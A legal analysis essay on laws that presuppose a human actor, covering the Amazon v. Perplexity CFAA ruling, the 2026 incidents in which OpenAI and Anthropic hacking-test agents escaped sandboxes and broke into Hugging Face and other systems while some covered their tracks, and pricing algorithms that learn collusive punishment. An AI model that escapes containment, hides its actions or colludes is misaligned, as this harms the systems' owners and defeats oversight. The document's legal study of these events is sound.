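Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent called the Assistant, which users can tell to find or buy things on Amazon. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which analyse them and send back instructions for navigating the site. The user's browser carries out the instructions, so Amazon's servers communicate only with the user's computer.

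Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its agents were not welcome in the store. Perplexity released Comet anyway and refused to send a user-agent string, a line of text that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) points out that browsers and privacy tools leave out such identification every day. It also suggests that Amazon has a commercial motive, because it designs its shop to tempt people into extra purchases, and this does not work on an agent sent to buy toilet paper. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and its broader Californian counterpart, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act.

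On 9 March 2026 the trial judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that protects a likely winner until trial. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* gives the judge's main reason: Amazon had not authorised Perplexity, and it made no difference that Amazon's customers had. The judge had a precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit held there that a website may shut out a company even if users have given it their passwords, and that carrying on after a cease-and-desist letter is unauthorized access. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit nevertheless paused the injunction on the day it was due to take effect.

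The appeal concerned who had accessed Amazon's computers, a question nobody had needed to ask in most earlier cases. According to a report carried by Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung said at the hearing that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy" and suggested that one could see the user as giving Perplexity a key, which it then uses to enter Amazon's computers.

On 4 August the court rejected the key analogy and cancelled the injunction. It was the first federal appeals court to apply the CFAA to an AI agent, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the court read "whoever" to mean a person. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the key sentence: "However advanced the Assistant currently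 is, it is a tool". The court also read "access" to mean entering a computer. The user's computer contacted Amazon's servers and Perplexity's servers never did, so the user had accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help. The Californian claim failed for the same reason. Although that statute defines access more broadly, it still applies to the person who accesses a computer or causes the access.

The point about "whoever" proves less than it seems to, because a company is a "whoever" too, both under the definition the judges cited from the firearms chapter of the criminal code and under the CFAA's own definition of a person. The fact that a tool isn't a person also doesn't excuse the person or company using it. The court had decided that the Assistant was a tool, but it still had to decide whose tool it was, and it could do that only by looking at the route the data took and the user's instructions.

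The court distinguished *Power Ventures* by the route the data took, since the company in that case had itself caused messages to go out on Facebook. Ropes & Gray note that the judges in *Power Ventures* had assumed the company accessed Facebook and focused on authorization. The court also had to address a 2022 trial-court decision, *Meta v. BrandTotal*, on a browser extension that passively collected data Facebook had already sent to the user. The Assistant does much more than that extension, but in both cases the company's servers had no contact with the website. EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief supporting this reading, welcomed the result as technically sound.

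This describes Comet accurately, but it is a weak basis for a legal line. Perplexity could run the same browser on its own servers and show the user its screen. The user would give the same order and receive the same toilet paper, and Amazon would be dealing with the same agent, yet Perplexity might now be the one accessing Amazon. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's article, expects courts to examine closely what each provider does for its users, with liability starting at a point nobody can yet identify.

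The dependence on user direction matters more for agents in general. The judges observed that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026). It needs the user's direction and instructions from Perplexity's servers. Cooley and Ropes & Gray both read the opinion as leaving room for a different result if an agent has more autonomy or its developer exercises more control. The court wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and confined its holding to the meaning of access on the record before it. A user who asks for a particular brand of toilet paper has plainly directed the purchase, but the direction is weaker if the user says "keep the house stocked" in January and the agent buys something in June. If an agent does something that nobody asked for in any form, user direction is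 no longer a reason to treat the user as the one who acted.

The ruling also raises the question of whether users are themselves hackers if they access Amazon through an agent that Amazon has forbidden, as a Techdirt headline warned. The court invoked the rule of lenity partly because Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to prosecution. The risk to users seems small after Van Buren, because customers with valid accounts are entering parts of the site open to them, and sending software to do it breaks at most the terms of service. The court added in a footnote that Amazon could still enforce those terms. On these facts, probably nobody has committed a federal crime, which seems right for routine shopping.

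Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case on 18 August, according to FindLaw, and on 10 September the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)). The case returned to the trial court, where Amazon filed a new complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint relies more on contract law than hacking law, and that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals judges something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the disputed statement concerns how the Assistant's traffic travels, Amazon is disputing the fact on which the ruling rests. The day before it filed the complaint, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's assistant, with a pop-up telling customers that an unauthorized agent was breaking the terms they had agreed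 to.

A contract claim can succeed where one under the CFAA fails. The Ninth Circuit held that hiQ, a company that copied public profiles from LinkedIn, had probably not violated the CFAA. LinkedIn later won under its user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban. But a website can sue for breach of contract only if it has a contract with someone, and the organisations that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents entered in July had no agreement with either developer about such access.

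### The July 2026 intrusions

In early July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) recounts that the company had reduced the models' safeguards and put them in a sandbox, an isolated test environment with a single controlled link to the outside. On 9 July the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in the software handling that link. Two days later they entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers.

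Hugging Face caught the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events. On 21 July, OpenAI acknowledged that the models responsible were its own and called the incident unprecedented (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026). Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

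The news led Anthropic to review the transcripts of its own hacking tests. It found that its Claude models had entered the production systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed. A configuration error had left some test environments connected to the internet, although the models' instructions said they had no internet access. According to Techdirt, some prompts also told the models that everything around them was simulated, so they treated the internet connection as part of the exercise.

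More such cases followed. By early October, OpenAI had acknowledged that its models had also accessed Australian government systems, and *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) described agents escaping from tests as seemingly routine.

### Did anyone commit an offence?

At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, suggested replacing the words "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" throughout the published accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion. The result, he said, would be something like an indictment with a confession attached. This substitution tests for a factual presupposition by changing only the actor. If an employee had done it, there would be little doubt about the crime, so the question is which elements of the crime are still met when an agent did it.

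The CFAA punishes only persons, so the agents cannot be defendants. Other laws that bind only persons have the same limit. OpenAI is a person under the CFAA, and in federal law a company is criminally liable when an employee commits a crime in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit.

*Access.* Neither of the facts that helped Perplexity is present here. OpenAI was running its own agents, not a customer's, and they contacted Hugging Face's systems without going through a customer's computer. *Morris* also helps a prosecutor, since it shows that someone can access a computer through a program that nobody is steering at the time. A defence lawyer could still argue that *Amazon* attributes a tool's conduct to whoever directed it, and that nobody directed this conduct. But that would mean thousands of entries into a computer involved no access, which is hard to accept.

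*Without authorization.* Hugging Face had not let the agents in. Unlike Van Buren, they went through doors that were closed to them.

Techdirt, drawing on press reports, describes the harm as copying data from an internal database. This is enough for section 1030(a)(2), which covers obtaining information, but less clearly enough for the damage offences. The Act defines damage as impairing the integrity or availability of data or systems, and copying a file leaves the original where it was. Techdirt thinks the lack of real damage, compared with the Morris case, counts against prosecution.

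*Intent.* No one has shown that anyone at OpenAI decided to enter Hugging Face's computers, and no court has treated an agent's pursuit of a goal as the intent of the company running it. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge". The department's charging policy requires prosecutors to be ready to show that the accused knew, at the time, why the access was unauthorized. That policy binds only prosecutors, but a private plaintiff such as Hugging Face would still have to prove that the access was intentional.

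Cohen and colleagues think section 1030(a)(5)(B), the offence of recklessly causing damage, offers a way round this, because running a highly capable model with its safeguards off, on a system with some connection to the internet, could amount to ignoring a known risk. The published facts support them on recklessness. The contents page of OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists two earlier episodes. In May, agents used one component of the test environment in unexpected ways to communicate with one another, and in early July they compromised the same component and caused an outage. A company that had seen this and carried on would have some trouble claiming it could not have imagined worse, though much depends on what it changed in between and on who knew.

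But proving recklessness is not enough. Section 1030(a)(5)(B) applies to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization and then recklessly causes damage. Recklessness is the standard only for the damage, so a prosecutor who proves that OpenAI was reckless about letting its agents out has still not proved that anyone meant them to enter Hugging Face.

The comparison with Morris fails for the same reason. Cohen and colleagues cite the case because Morris's program spread and did harm without further direction from him, and many people asked online why OpenAI should be treated differently. But Morris wrote his program to enter computers on which he had no account, and was surprised only that it crashed them, whereas OpenAI did not expect the entry itself. Cohen and colleagues also cite *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a Porsche software update unexpectedly damaged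 customers' cars and the court found that the owner had adequately alleged intent. Porsche had also intended the access, since it meant the update to reach the cars.

OpenAI did intend its models to hack, since the test was meant to measure how well they could do it, but it intended them to attack only the targets it had set up for the purpose. Similarly, if a man at a rifle range misses and his bullet goes through a neighbour's window, he meant to shoot, but not at the window. He may well have to pay for the damage, and he may deserve worse if the range had no wall behind the targets, but that is still a different wrong from aiming at the house.

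Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, offered Johnson a more promising argument. Only the first company to suffer such an incident can say it did not know what its agents might do, he said, and after several, the next one is at least knowing. This is plausible as a matter of blame, but it faces two legal obstacles. Knowledge of a result usually requires near-certainty, and a company can know that agents sometimes escape without being nearly certain that these ones will. Congress also deliberately replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in section 1030(a)(2), so knowledge might not be enough. Still, if a company ran the same test in the same way after a dozen escapes, a jury might reasonably stop believing that the thirteenth was an accident.

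Anthropic's position is stronger than OpenAI's. Its staff apparently believed that the test environments were closed, and a misconfiguration sounds like carelessness, which falls short of recklessness unless somebody had noticed the risk. Its case also shows that looking for intent inside the agent would not make the law simple. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the Hugging Face intrusion, tried to steal data and covered their tracks. In a human being, that would be good evidence of a guilty mind. Claude models that had been told they were in a simulation would have, if they were people, a good defence of honest mistake. Two victims in much the same position would therefore get different answers because of the wording of a prompt.

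So there was probably no offence, and Techdirt describes this as the general view. Enforcement could still depend on who the defendant is. Techdirt quotes a suggestion by the news site TechCrunch that the Justice Department might be more willing to bring a case if the agents had come from a Chinese company.

### Is this a gap?

One could argue that nothing has gone wrong with the CFAA. Congress deliberately included the mental state requirement, and a defendant who lacks the required intent goes free, as the law provides. On this view, an agent's escape is an industrial accident, and criminal law leaves most accidents to other branches of law.

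Congress required intent in order to spare users who open the wrong file by accident, since they do little harm and stop when they notice. The requirement excused hardly anyone dangerous, because a sustained break-in, with thousands of steps and a search for valuable data, needed a person who had decided to break in. Hacking law therefore presupposes, as Sokhansanj (2026) notes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, that a human intended the break-in. AI agents have made that presupposition false, so the intent requirement now also excuses the owners of agents that carry out sustained break-ins no human intended.

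Since 1994 the CFAA has let victims sue for their losses, but a lawsuit by Hugging Face would lack the same element as a prosecution, even though the company had to investigate and repair its systems as it would after any other attack. The Act would therefore fail to compensate a victim of a break-in, even if one reasonably thinks that its criminal penalties are meant for wicked people and that there were none here.

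The British Act has the same weakness. Section 1 requires an intent to secure access and knowledge that the access is unauthorised. Since a 2006 amendment, section 3 has punished people who are reckless about impairing a computer, but they must still know that what they are doing to it is unauthorised. As in the American provision, recklessness about the damage is enough only when somebody has knowingly done something forbidden.

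### The official response

President Trump signed the first relevant measure, Executive Order 14409 on AI innovation and security, on 2 June 2026, before the agents escaped. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to "prioritize the enforcement" of the CFAA against anyone who uses AI to access or damage computers illegally, and mentions the use of AI agents to obtain data for criminal purposes. Cohen and colleagues write that, because of the order, companies that test agents with reduced safeguards may face legal exposure that did not exist a few months earlier. This seems too strong, because a president can tell prosecutors which cases to prioritize but cannot remove an element of a crime from a statute. The order targets people who send agents to steal, whom the CFAA already covered.

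After the July incidents, a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI about its testing (Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Alabama issued a subpoena in August, citing a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" (Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)). These complaints are about carelessness, which the hacking statutes do not punish. Some of the experts Johnson interviewed would therefore turn to the Federal Trade Commission, which could treat an unauthorized hack by a company's agent as an unfair or deceptive trade practice without having to show that anyone intended the hack.

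Private lawsuits have a similar advantage if they rest on negligence, the ordinary claim that someone failed to take reasonable care. Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026, removes one defence to such claims. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused it autonomously. This attribution rule is limited. The plaintiff must still prove carelessness and causation, and the defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly to blame.

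The section would help Hugging Face in a negligence suit, because it removes the most obvious excuse. It would do little under the hacking statutes, because a company that says "none of us intended this access" is denying that the plaintiff has proved an element of the claim, not raising the forbidden defence. A state also cannot rewrite the elements of a federal law. In September 2026 a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, went to court in response to the intrusions. Campaigning groups can hardly use the CFAA to bring such cases, because it gives a claim only to someone who has suffered damage or loss from a violation.

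Congress could close the gap directly. At the hearing on 30 September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, called for AI companies to be liable when their agents attack others. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes this position as at odds with much of his party and the White House. By the next day, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced a bill to make both the operators and the developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham (2026), *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*).

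According to 葉, a bill called the AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the CFAA. Operators would be liable if they knew their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of hacking. The Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases. Murphy said executives might go to prison.

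The test for operators would probably not cover the July intrusions unless prosecutors could show that somebody at OpenAI knew they were going to happen. The test for developers would cover them, since OpenAI and Anthropic knew that their agents could hack and were measuring how well. The trial would then be about whether a sandbox with one link to the outside, or a misconfigured one, was a reasonable safeguard. Judges and juries routinely answer such questions in negligence cases, and this is a much better question than whether a company intended what its software did.

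The drawback is that almost every advanced model is now "capable of hacking", so in practice a developer's criminal liability would depend on what counts as "reasonable". Congress seldom punishes mere carelessness with prison, and a developer that publishes a model for anyone to run might be held liable even though a stranger had removed its safeguards. Applying the carelessness standard only to civil claims, and requiring something closer to recklessness for crimes, would resolve most of this problem.

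Bailey told Johnson that even changing the law might not help, because statutes like the CFAA are supposed to be technology-neutral and a bill about AI agents would not be. But the CFAA's neutrality left the gap, since the statute names no device and assumes, without saying so, that the intruder is human. Congress could also write a neutral amendment, for example by punishing anyone who recklessly releases any kind of program onto other people's computers. That offence would have covered Morris as well, and more simply than the one he was convicted of.

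## Which other laws presuppose a human actor?

The intent requirement in hacking law reflects a much wider assumption that whoever acts is a person. Legal duties bind only persons. A company counts as a person, but it acts through its directors and staff, and *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues) points out that lawmakers regulate companies by regulating those people. A dog cannot break the law, so if it bites a postman, he can recover damages only because some rule makes the owner liable. AI agents are in the same position as the dog, and what they do has no legal status until a rule assigns it to someone.

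*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) gives the example of a founder who starts a company with AI agents instead of staff. One agent scrapes websites for market research, another searches patent databases for ideas, and a third writes glowing forecasts for investors. If employees had scraped the sites unlawfully or misled the investors, the company would be liable under respondeat superior, the rule that makes employers liable for wrongs that employees commit at work. But the rule applies only if the employee committed a wrong, and an AI agent cannot commit one because it has no legal duties.

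O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, calls this the Law-Grounding Problem. He writes that telling AI systems to follow the law is currently a bit like telling cows to follow it. The easiest way around this problem is to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law, as Paul Ohm did with the Hugging Face intrusion. Legislators have begun to make the same comparison. According to Kolt, California's and New York's new laws on advanced AI both mention the risk that a model will do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

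O'Keefe thinks this substitution will work less and less well. An AI agent may soon be able to copy itself, erase its own memory and deal with hundreds of people at once, and a jury can hardly decide what a human would be guilty of for doing things no human can do. He and his colleagues would instead make AI agents "legal actors", which have duties but no rights. The usual objection is that an agent is a tool, and we blame the stabber, not the knife. They reply that if a knife could detect that it was about to be used for murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

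Other critics worry that putting duties on software lets its makers escape responsibility. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that the makers would have to ensure that their agents obey. But then enforcement would depend mainly on the makers, since an agent has no money to pay a fine. The agent's own duty is useful mainly because respondeat superior, which makes a principal liable for its agent's wrongs, requires the agent to have breached a duty. A legislature can often get the same result more simply with an attribution rule, which assigns legal responsibility for what a machine or another person does. The rules on driving are an example.

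### Drivers

Article 8 of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, the 1968 treaty behind most European traffic codes, requires that "Every moving vehicle or combination of vehicles shall have a driver", and the treaty defines a driver as a person. Today the article looks like a ban on driverless cars, though its drafters were presumably thinking of runaway carts and straying cows, since it also recommends that countries require a driver for cattle. They took it for granted that a moving vehicle without a person in charge is out of control.

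The parties fixed this by adding Article 34 *bis* to the treaty, which took effect in 2022. It treats the requirement of a driver as satisfied while a vehicle uses an automated system that complies with national law. This makes the car legal but leaves each country to decide who is responsible if it runs a red light. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company responsible for every approved self-driving car and protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself.

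In California the problem was partly paperwork. The state's vehicle code already defined the "operator" of an autonomous car as the person in the driver's seat or, if there was none, whoever switched the technology on. But police wrote tickets for moving violations to a driver at the roadside. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo, a driverless taxi, after it made an illegal U-turn in front of their drink-driving checkpoint. They had to let it go, and the department said its citation books had no box for "robot". Since July 2026, state law has let officers send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, which the company must pass on to the motor vehicle regulator.

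Texas had avoided the problem in 2017 with one sentence that treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator for the purpose of traffic law. California's solution fits the facts better, though, because a ticket punishes one driver for one turn, while a fault in Waymo's software could produce the same illegal turn all over the state. A regulator who collects the notices can see the pattern and act on the company's permit.

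### Authors and inventors

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist in Missouri, tried to register copyright in a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* and named his program, the Creativity Machine, as its only author. The Copyright Act of 1976 gives copyright to the "author" but never defines the word. In March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against him. It relied on provisions that make sense only for people, such as those under which copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus seventy years and some rights pass to the author's widow or widower. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

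His patent applications named another system, DABUS, as the inventor of a food container and a flashing light. The US patent statute is more explicit, since it defines an inventor as an "individual". The US appeals court for patent cases held in 2022 that this means a human being, and the UK Supreme Court reached the same result under British law in 2023. An Australian judge accepted DABUS as an inventor in 2021, but a larger bench reversed that decision the next year. South Africa did grant a patent, but its patent office does not examine whether inventions qualify for one.

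Whether a presupposition has failed is less clear here than with the driverless taxi. Copyright and patents exist to encourage people to create things. The trial judge in the copyright case rightly remarked that machines need no encouragement, but a drug company deciding whether to spend millions on running one does. If the only change is that a program replaces a chemist as the inventor, the public still wants the drug and somebody still has to pay for finding it.

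Thaler's cases are also unusual because he insisted that no human had contributed, whereas most applicants name themselves as inventors. Under patent law, the inventor is whoever conceived the invention, and judges define conception as the formation of a definite idea in the inventor's mind. This presupposes that an invention exists in somebody's head before it exists anywhere else. If a program proposes ten thousand molecules and a chemist picks one, it is hard to say whose idea the drug was. In November 2025 the US patent office told its examiners to treat AI as a tool and apply the ordinary test of conception to the people involved. The office relies largely on what applicants declare, so Thaler lost in part because he was candid, and a less scrupulous applicant could have named himself as the inventor of the container.

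Legislators can write an attribution rule here as well. Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 defined the author of a computer-generated work as the person who made the arrangements necessary for creating it. That person might be the user who typed the prompt or the company that built the model, but not the model itself.

### Witnesses

In the United States, the rule against hearsay generally bars evidence of what somebody said outside court if a party offers it to prove that what they said is true. The rule exists so that a jury can watch the other side cross-examine whoever makes a claim. The Federal Rules of Evidence define the speaker, or "declarant", as a person, so the rule leaves out machines. This did little harm when the machines were thermometers and clocks, which make no judgments and can be checked against other thermometers and clocks.

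An AI system that matches a face to a police photograph makes something like a judgment. A witness who only pressed the button and has no idea how the program works can now tell a jury that it identified the defendant. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman 2026), written for the judges and lawyers who draft the federal rules, explains that the hearsay rule probably does not apply, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. Courts usually exclude a person's statement when that person is unavailable for cross-examination, which also pressures the party to bring the person to court. Excluding a program's output can't have that effect, because there is nobody to bring.

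The committee therefore turned to the law on expert witnesses. Rule 702 requires an expert's opinion to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. It covers an expert who uses AI to reach a conclusion, but it does not clearly cover AI output offered without an expert. The proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the same standards to such output if it would count as expert testimony coming from a human witness. This is again the substitution that O'Keefe describes. It works better here than it would for crimes, because judges need only ask whether the method is reliable, and they can ask that about a program as easily as about a person.

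The committee published the rule for comment in August 2025. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments. Most commentators thought the original phrase "machine-generated" was too broad. A few thought there was not yet a problem to solve, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that prosecutors were already presenting AI results without experts. Commentators also disagreed about whether AI evidence should always need an expert to vouch for it.

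On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to go ahead with the rule for now. It redrafted it to cover only "artificial intelligence" and to require notice to the other side and, except in exceptional circumstances, an expert. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee above it sent the proposal back for more study in June, together with the separate problem of faked recordings. Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*, reported that the drafters were also reviewing a survey of nearly 1,000 judges. The drafters scheduled an October symposium on whether the rules are needed, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version of the rule was more than three years away.

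Until then, when the prosecution uses a face-matching program's result without expert testimony, the defendant has to rely on general rules, such as the judge's power to exclude evidence that is more prejudicial than useful. Whether those rules are enough depends on the judge and on whether the defence can afford its own expert.

### Clients

Attorney–client privilege lets people keep confidential communications with their lawyer from a court if the purpose was legal advice. Nobody needed to extend it to friends or reference books, because people who wanted useful advice about their own case usually had to ask a lawyer, whereas now they can ask a chatbot.

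Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, did so in 2025 after learning that he was the target of a criminal investigation. Prosecutors later charged him with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. He used Anthropic's Claude, without his lawyers suggesting it, to write reports on what he might argue in his defence. He put in information that his lawyers had given him, then shared the reports with them. When FBI agents searched his home in November, they seized about 31 of these documents, and his lawyers claimed privilege.

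Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, rejected the privilege claim because Claude is not an attorney, which was enough to decide the point. Quoting a law professor, he added that every recognised privilege depends on "a trusting human relationship", and that no such relationship can exist between a user and a platform. He also found that Heppner's exchanges were not confidential, because the privacy policy allowed Anthropic to train on them and disclose them to third parties. Finally, he found that Heppner was not seeking legal advice, since he acted on his own initiative and Claude disclaims giving any.

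The first reason is hard to fault as a reading of the rule, but the others are weaker. When prosecutors asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, it answered that it was not a lawyer, but that is poor evidence of what Heppner wanted from it. The reasoning about confidentiality would also apply to email, since providers can read their customers' messages, yet the court in *Warshak* still protected those messages. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, consider a defendant who uses an AI translator. Rakoff held that Heppner gave up any privilege in his lawyers' information by sharing it with Claude. On that reasoning, a client who needs an AI translator to read his lawyer's letters might lose the privilege in them.

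The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the ruling by arguing that a user holds a conversation with a chatbot, unlike with a word processor. That describes how people use chatbots, but it is also an argument for privilege, because people confide in an interlocutor and the privilege exists because frank conversations produce better advice. Rakoff himself allowed for an exception, writing that if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, it might have counted as their agent, much as an accountant can.

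Courts have been more generous under a related rule, the work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for a lawsuit. But Rakoff denied Heppner this protection too, holding that the doctrine's purpose is to protect lawyers' thinking and that Heppner's lawyers had not asked for the reports. On 10 February, the day Rakoff announced his decision from the bench, a magistrate judge in Michigan reached the opposite result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. Wilson Elser's *Two Federal Courts Chart Seemingly Opposite Paths on Work Product Protection* explains that the plaintiff had no lawyer and had used ChatGPT to prepare her own case. The federal rule for civil lawsuits protects material prepared by a party as well as by a lawyer, which makes her claim easier than Heppner's.

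In June the Texas Business Court agreed with the Michigan judge. Its judge read the disputed ChatGPT conversations in private and, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026), rejected the argument that sharing information with ChatGPT necessarily gives up the protection. *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a New York court departed from *Heppner* within days of that ruling. So for now, a litigant's chats are better protected in a civil suit than in a criminal investigation, where they may matter more. *ChatGPT como testigo* (Racovsky, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* count of at least 12 cases in two years that used people's chatbot histories.

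### Agreements between rivals

The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American competition statute, forbids every "contract, combination in the form of trust or otherwise, or conspiracy" that restrains trade. If two shops agree to raise their prices, their managers can go to prison, but if each watches the other and follows its price upwards, they have usually done nothing illegal, because there was no agreement. The distinction works as long as rivals find it hard to keep prices high without talking to one another. That was never quite true of two petrol stations on a remote road, but in most markets somebody would sooner or later undercut the others.

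*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello, 2020) tested whether software changes this. Simple learning programs repeatedly set prices for competing sellers in a simulated market. They started with no knowledge of the market and could not communicate, and each saw only past prices and its own profits. On a scale where 0 is the profit under full competition and 100 is the profit of a monopoly, two programs typically ended up between 70 and 90. In the main version of the experiment, the figure was 64 with three sellers and 56 with four.

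The researchers then forced one program to cut its price. Its rival cut its price too, and over the next few rounds both prices returned to their earlier level. This matters more than the profit figures because it suggests that the programs had learned to punish undercutting, which is how a human cartel holds together, and had not simply failed to find the competitive price.

The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, in a market that never changed, which would be impractical for a shop. But a seller could train its program in a simulation first, and newer systems need less practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), pricing agents built on a language model reached high prices within a few hundred rounds, and small changes in their instructions affected how high. Assad and colleagues (2024) studied a real market,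 German petrol stations. Where two stations competed, margins rose if both seemed to have adopted pricing software and did not change if only one had. The researchers had to infer from price patterns which stations used it, so this evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive.

Enforcers have mostly pursued rivals who use the same software. The Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024 over a program that used competing landlords' private data to recommend rents to them, and agreed to a settlement the next year. The department could point to the landlords' contracts with a common supplier. California's law, in force since January 2026, concerns pricing algorithms that two or more firms share. A gap remains, because neither the department's argument nor California's law would apply to two shops whose separately written programs learn to keep prices high.

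The law had a good reason to require an agreement. In 1962 the antitrust scholar Donald Turner argued that a court could not sensibly order a business to ignore its rivals' prices when setting its own. In 2018 the economist Joseph Harrington pointed out that software is different, because an investigator can examine a pricing program, test how it reacts to a price cut, and tell the firm to replace it. It would be hard to distinguish a program that punishes rivals from one that merely responds to them, but the distinction would depend on what the program does, so nobody would have to show a meeting of minds between two machines.

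### Laws that demand a human

In most of these examples, lawmakers assumed a human without any particular reason to want one, but other laws require a human on purpose. Rinehart (2026) collects US examples in *Human-by-Law* and predicts that such laws will limit how far AI changes the economy. Around a fifth of jobs need a licence or formal certification. Freight trains must carry two crew members, and airliners must have a pilot and copilot even when automated systems do most of the flying. A doctor must make the final diagnosis, and corporate officers must certify regulatory filings. Rhode Island requires grocery stores to staff one checkout for every three self-checkouts, and seven states have recently passed laws requiring a human in decisions about insurance coverage.

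We can tell the two kinds apart by what happens when software takes over the job. If a law only presupposes a human, the software gets through or something goes wrong that nobody chose, whereas a law that demands a human makes the software stop, as intended. The Rhode Island legislators knew about the machines when they wrote their rule.

Rinehart's list also includes some harder cases. The people who first wrote medical licensing laws wanted to keep out quacks, and excluded software only because they had not thought of it. He also cites a federal court that upheld North Carolina's rule against unlicensed surveying in the case of a drone operator who made maps. The rule kept out an unlicensed person, so the court did not have to decide whether a program could hold a licence. If an AI system one day diagnoses better than the average doctor, a law meant to protect patients from bad diagnoses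 will keep good ones from them unless a human doctor signs them. The legislature would then have to decide whether it wants a human for some other reason, such as having somebody to sue.

Laws that require a human decision can also fail because of an unstated assumption. A law that requires a doctor to decide each insurance claim assumes that a doctor who signs a refusal has thought about it. If a program drafts the refusals and the doctor approves one every ten seconds, the insurer still complies with the wording of the law. Requiring a human is therefore a weaker protection than it looks, unless the law also requires that the human have enough time or information to disagree.

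### Officials who can refuse

Some limits on government power presuppose that every abuse of that power needs the cooperation of people who could refuse. American soldiers must disobey some unlawful orders, even from the president. Civil servants have some right to refuse illegal instructions, although its extent is unclear. Officials who violate people's rights may face prosecution or a lawsuit.

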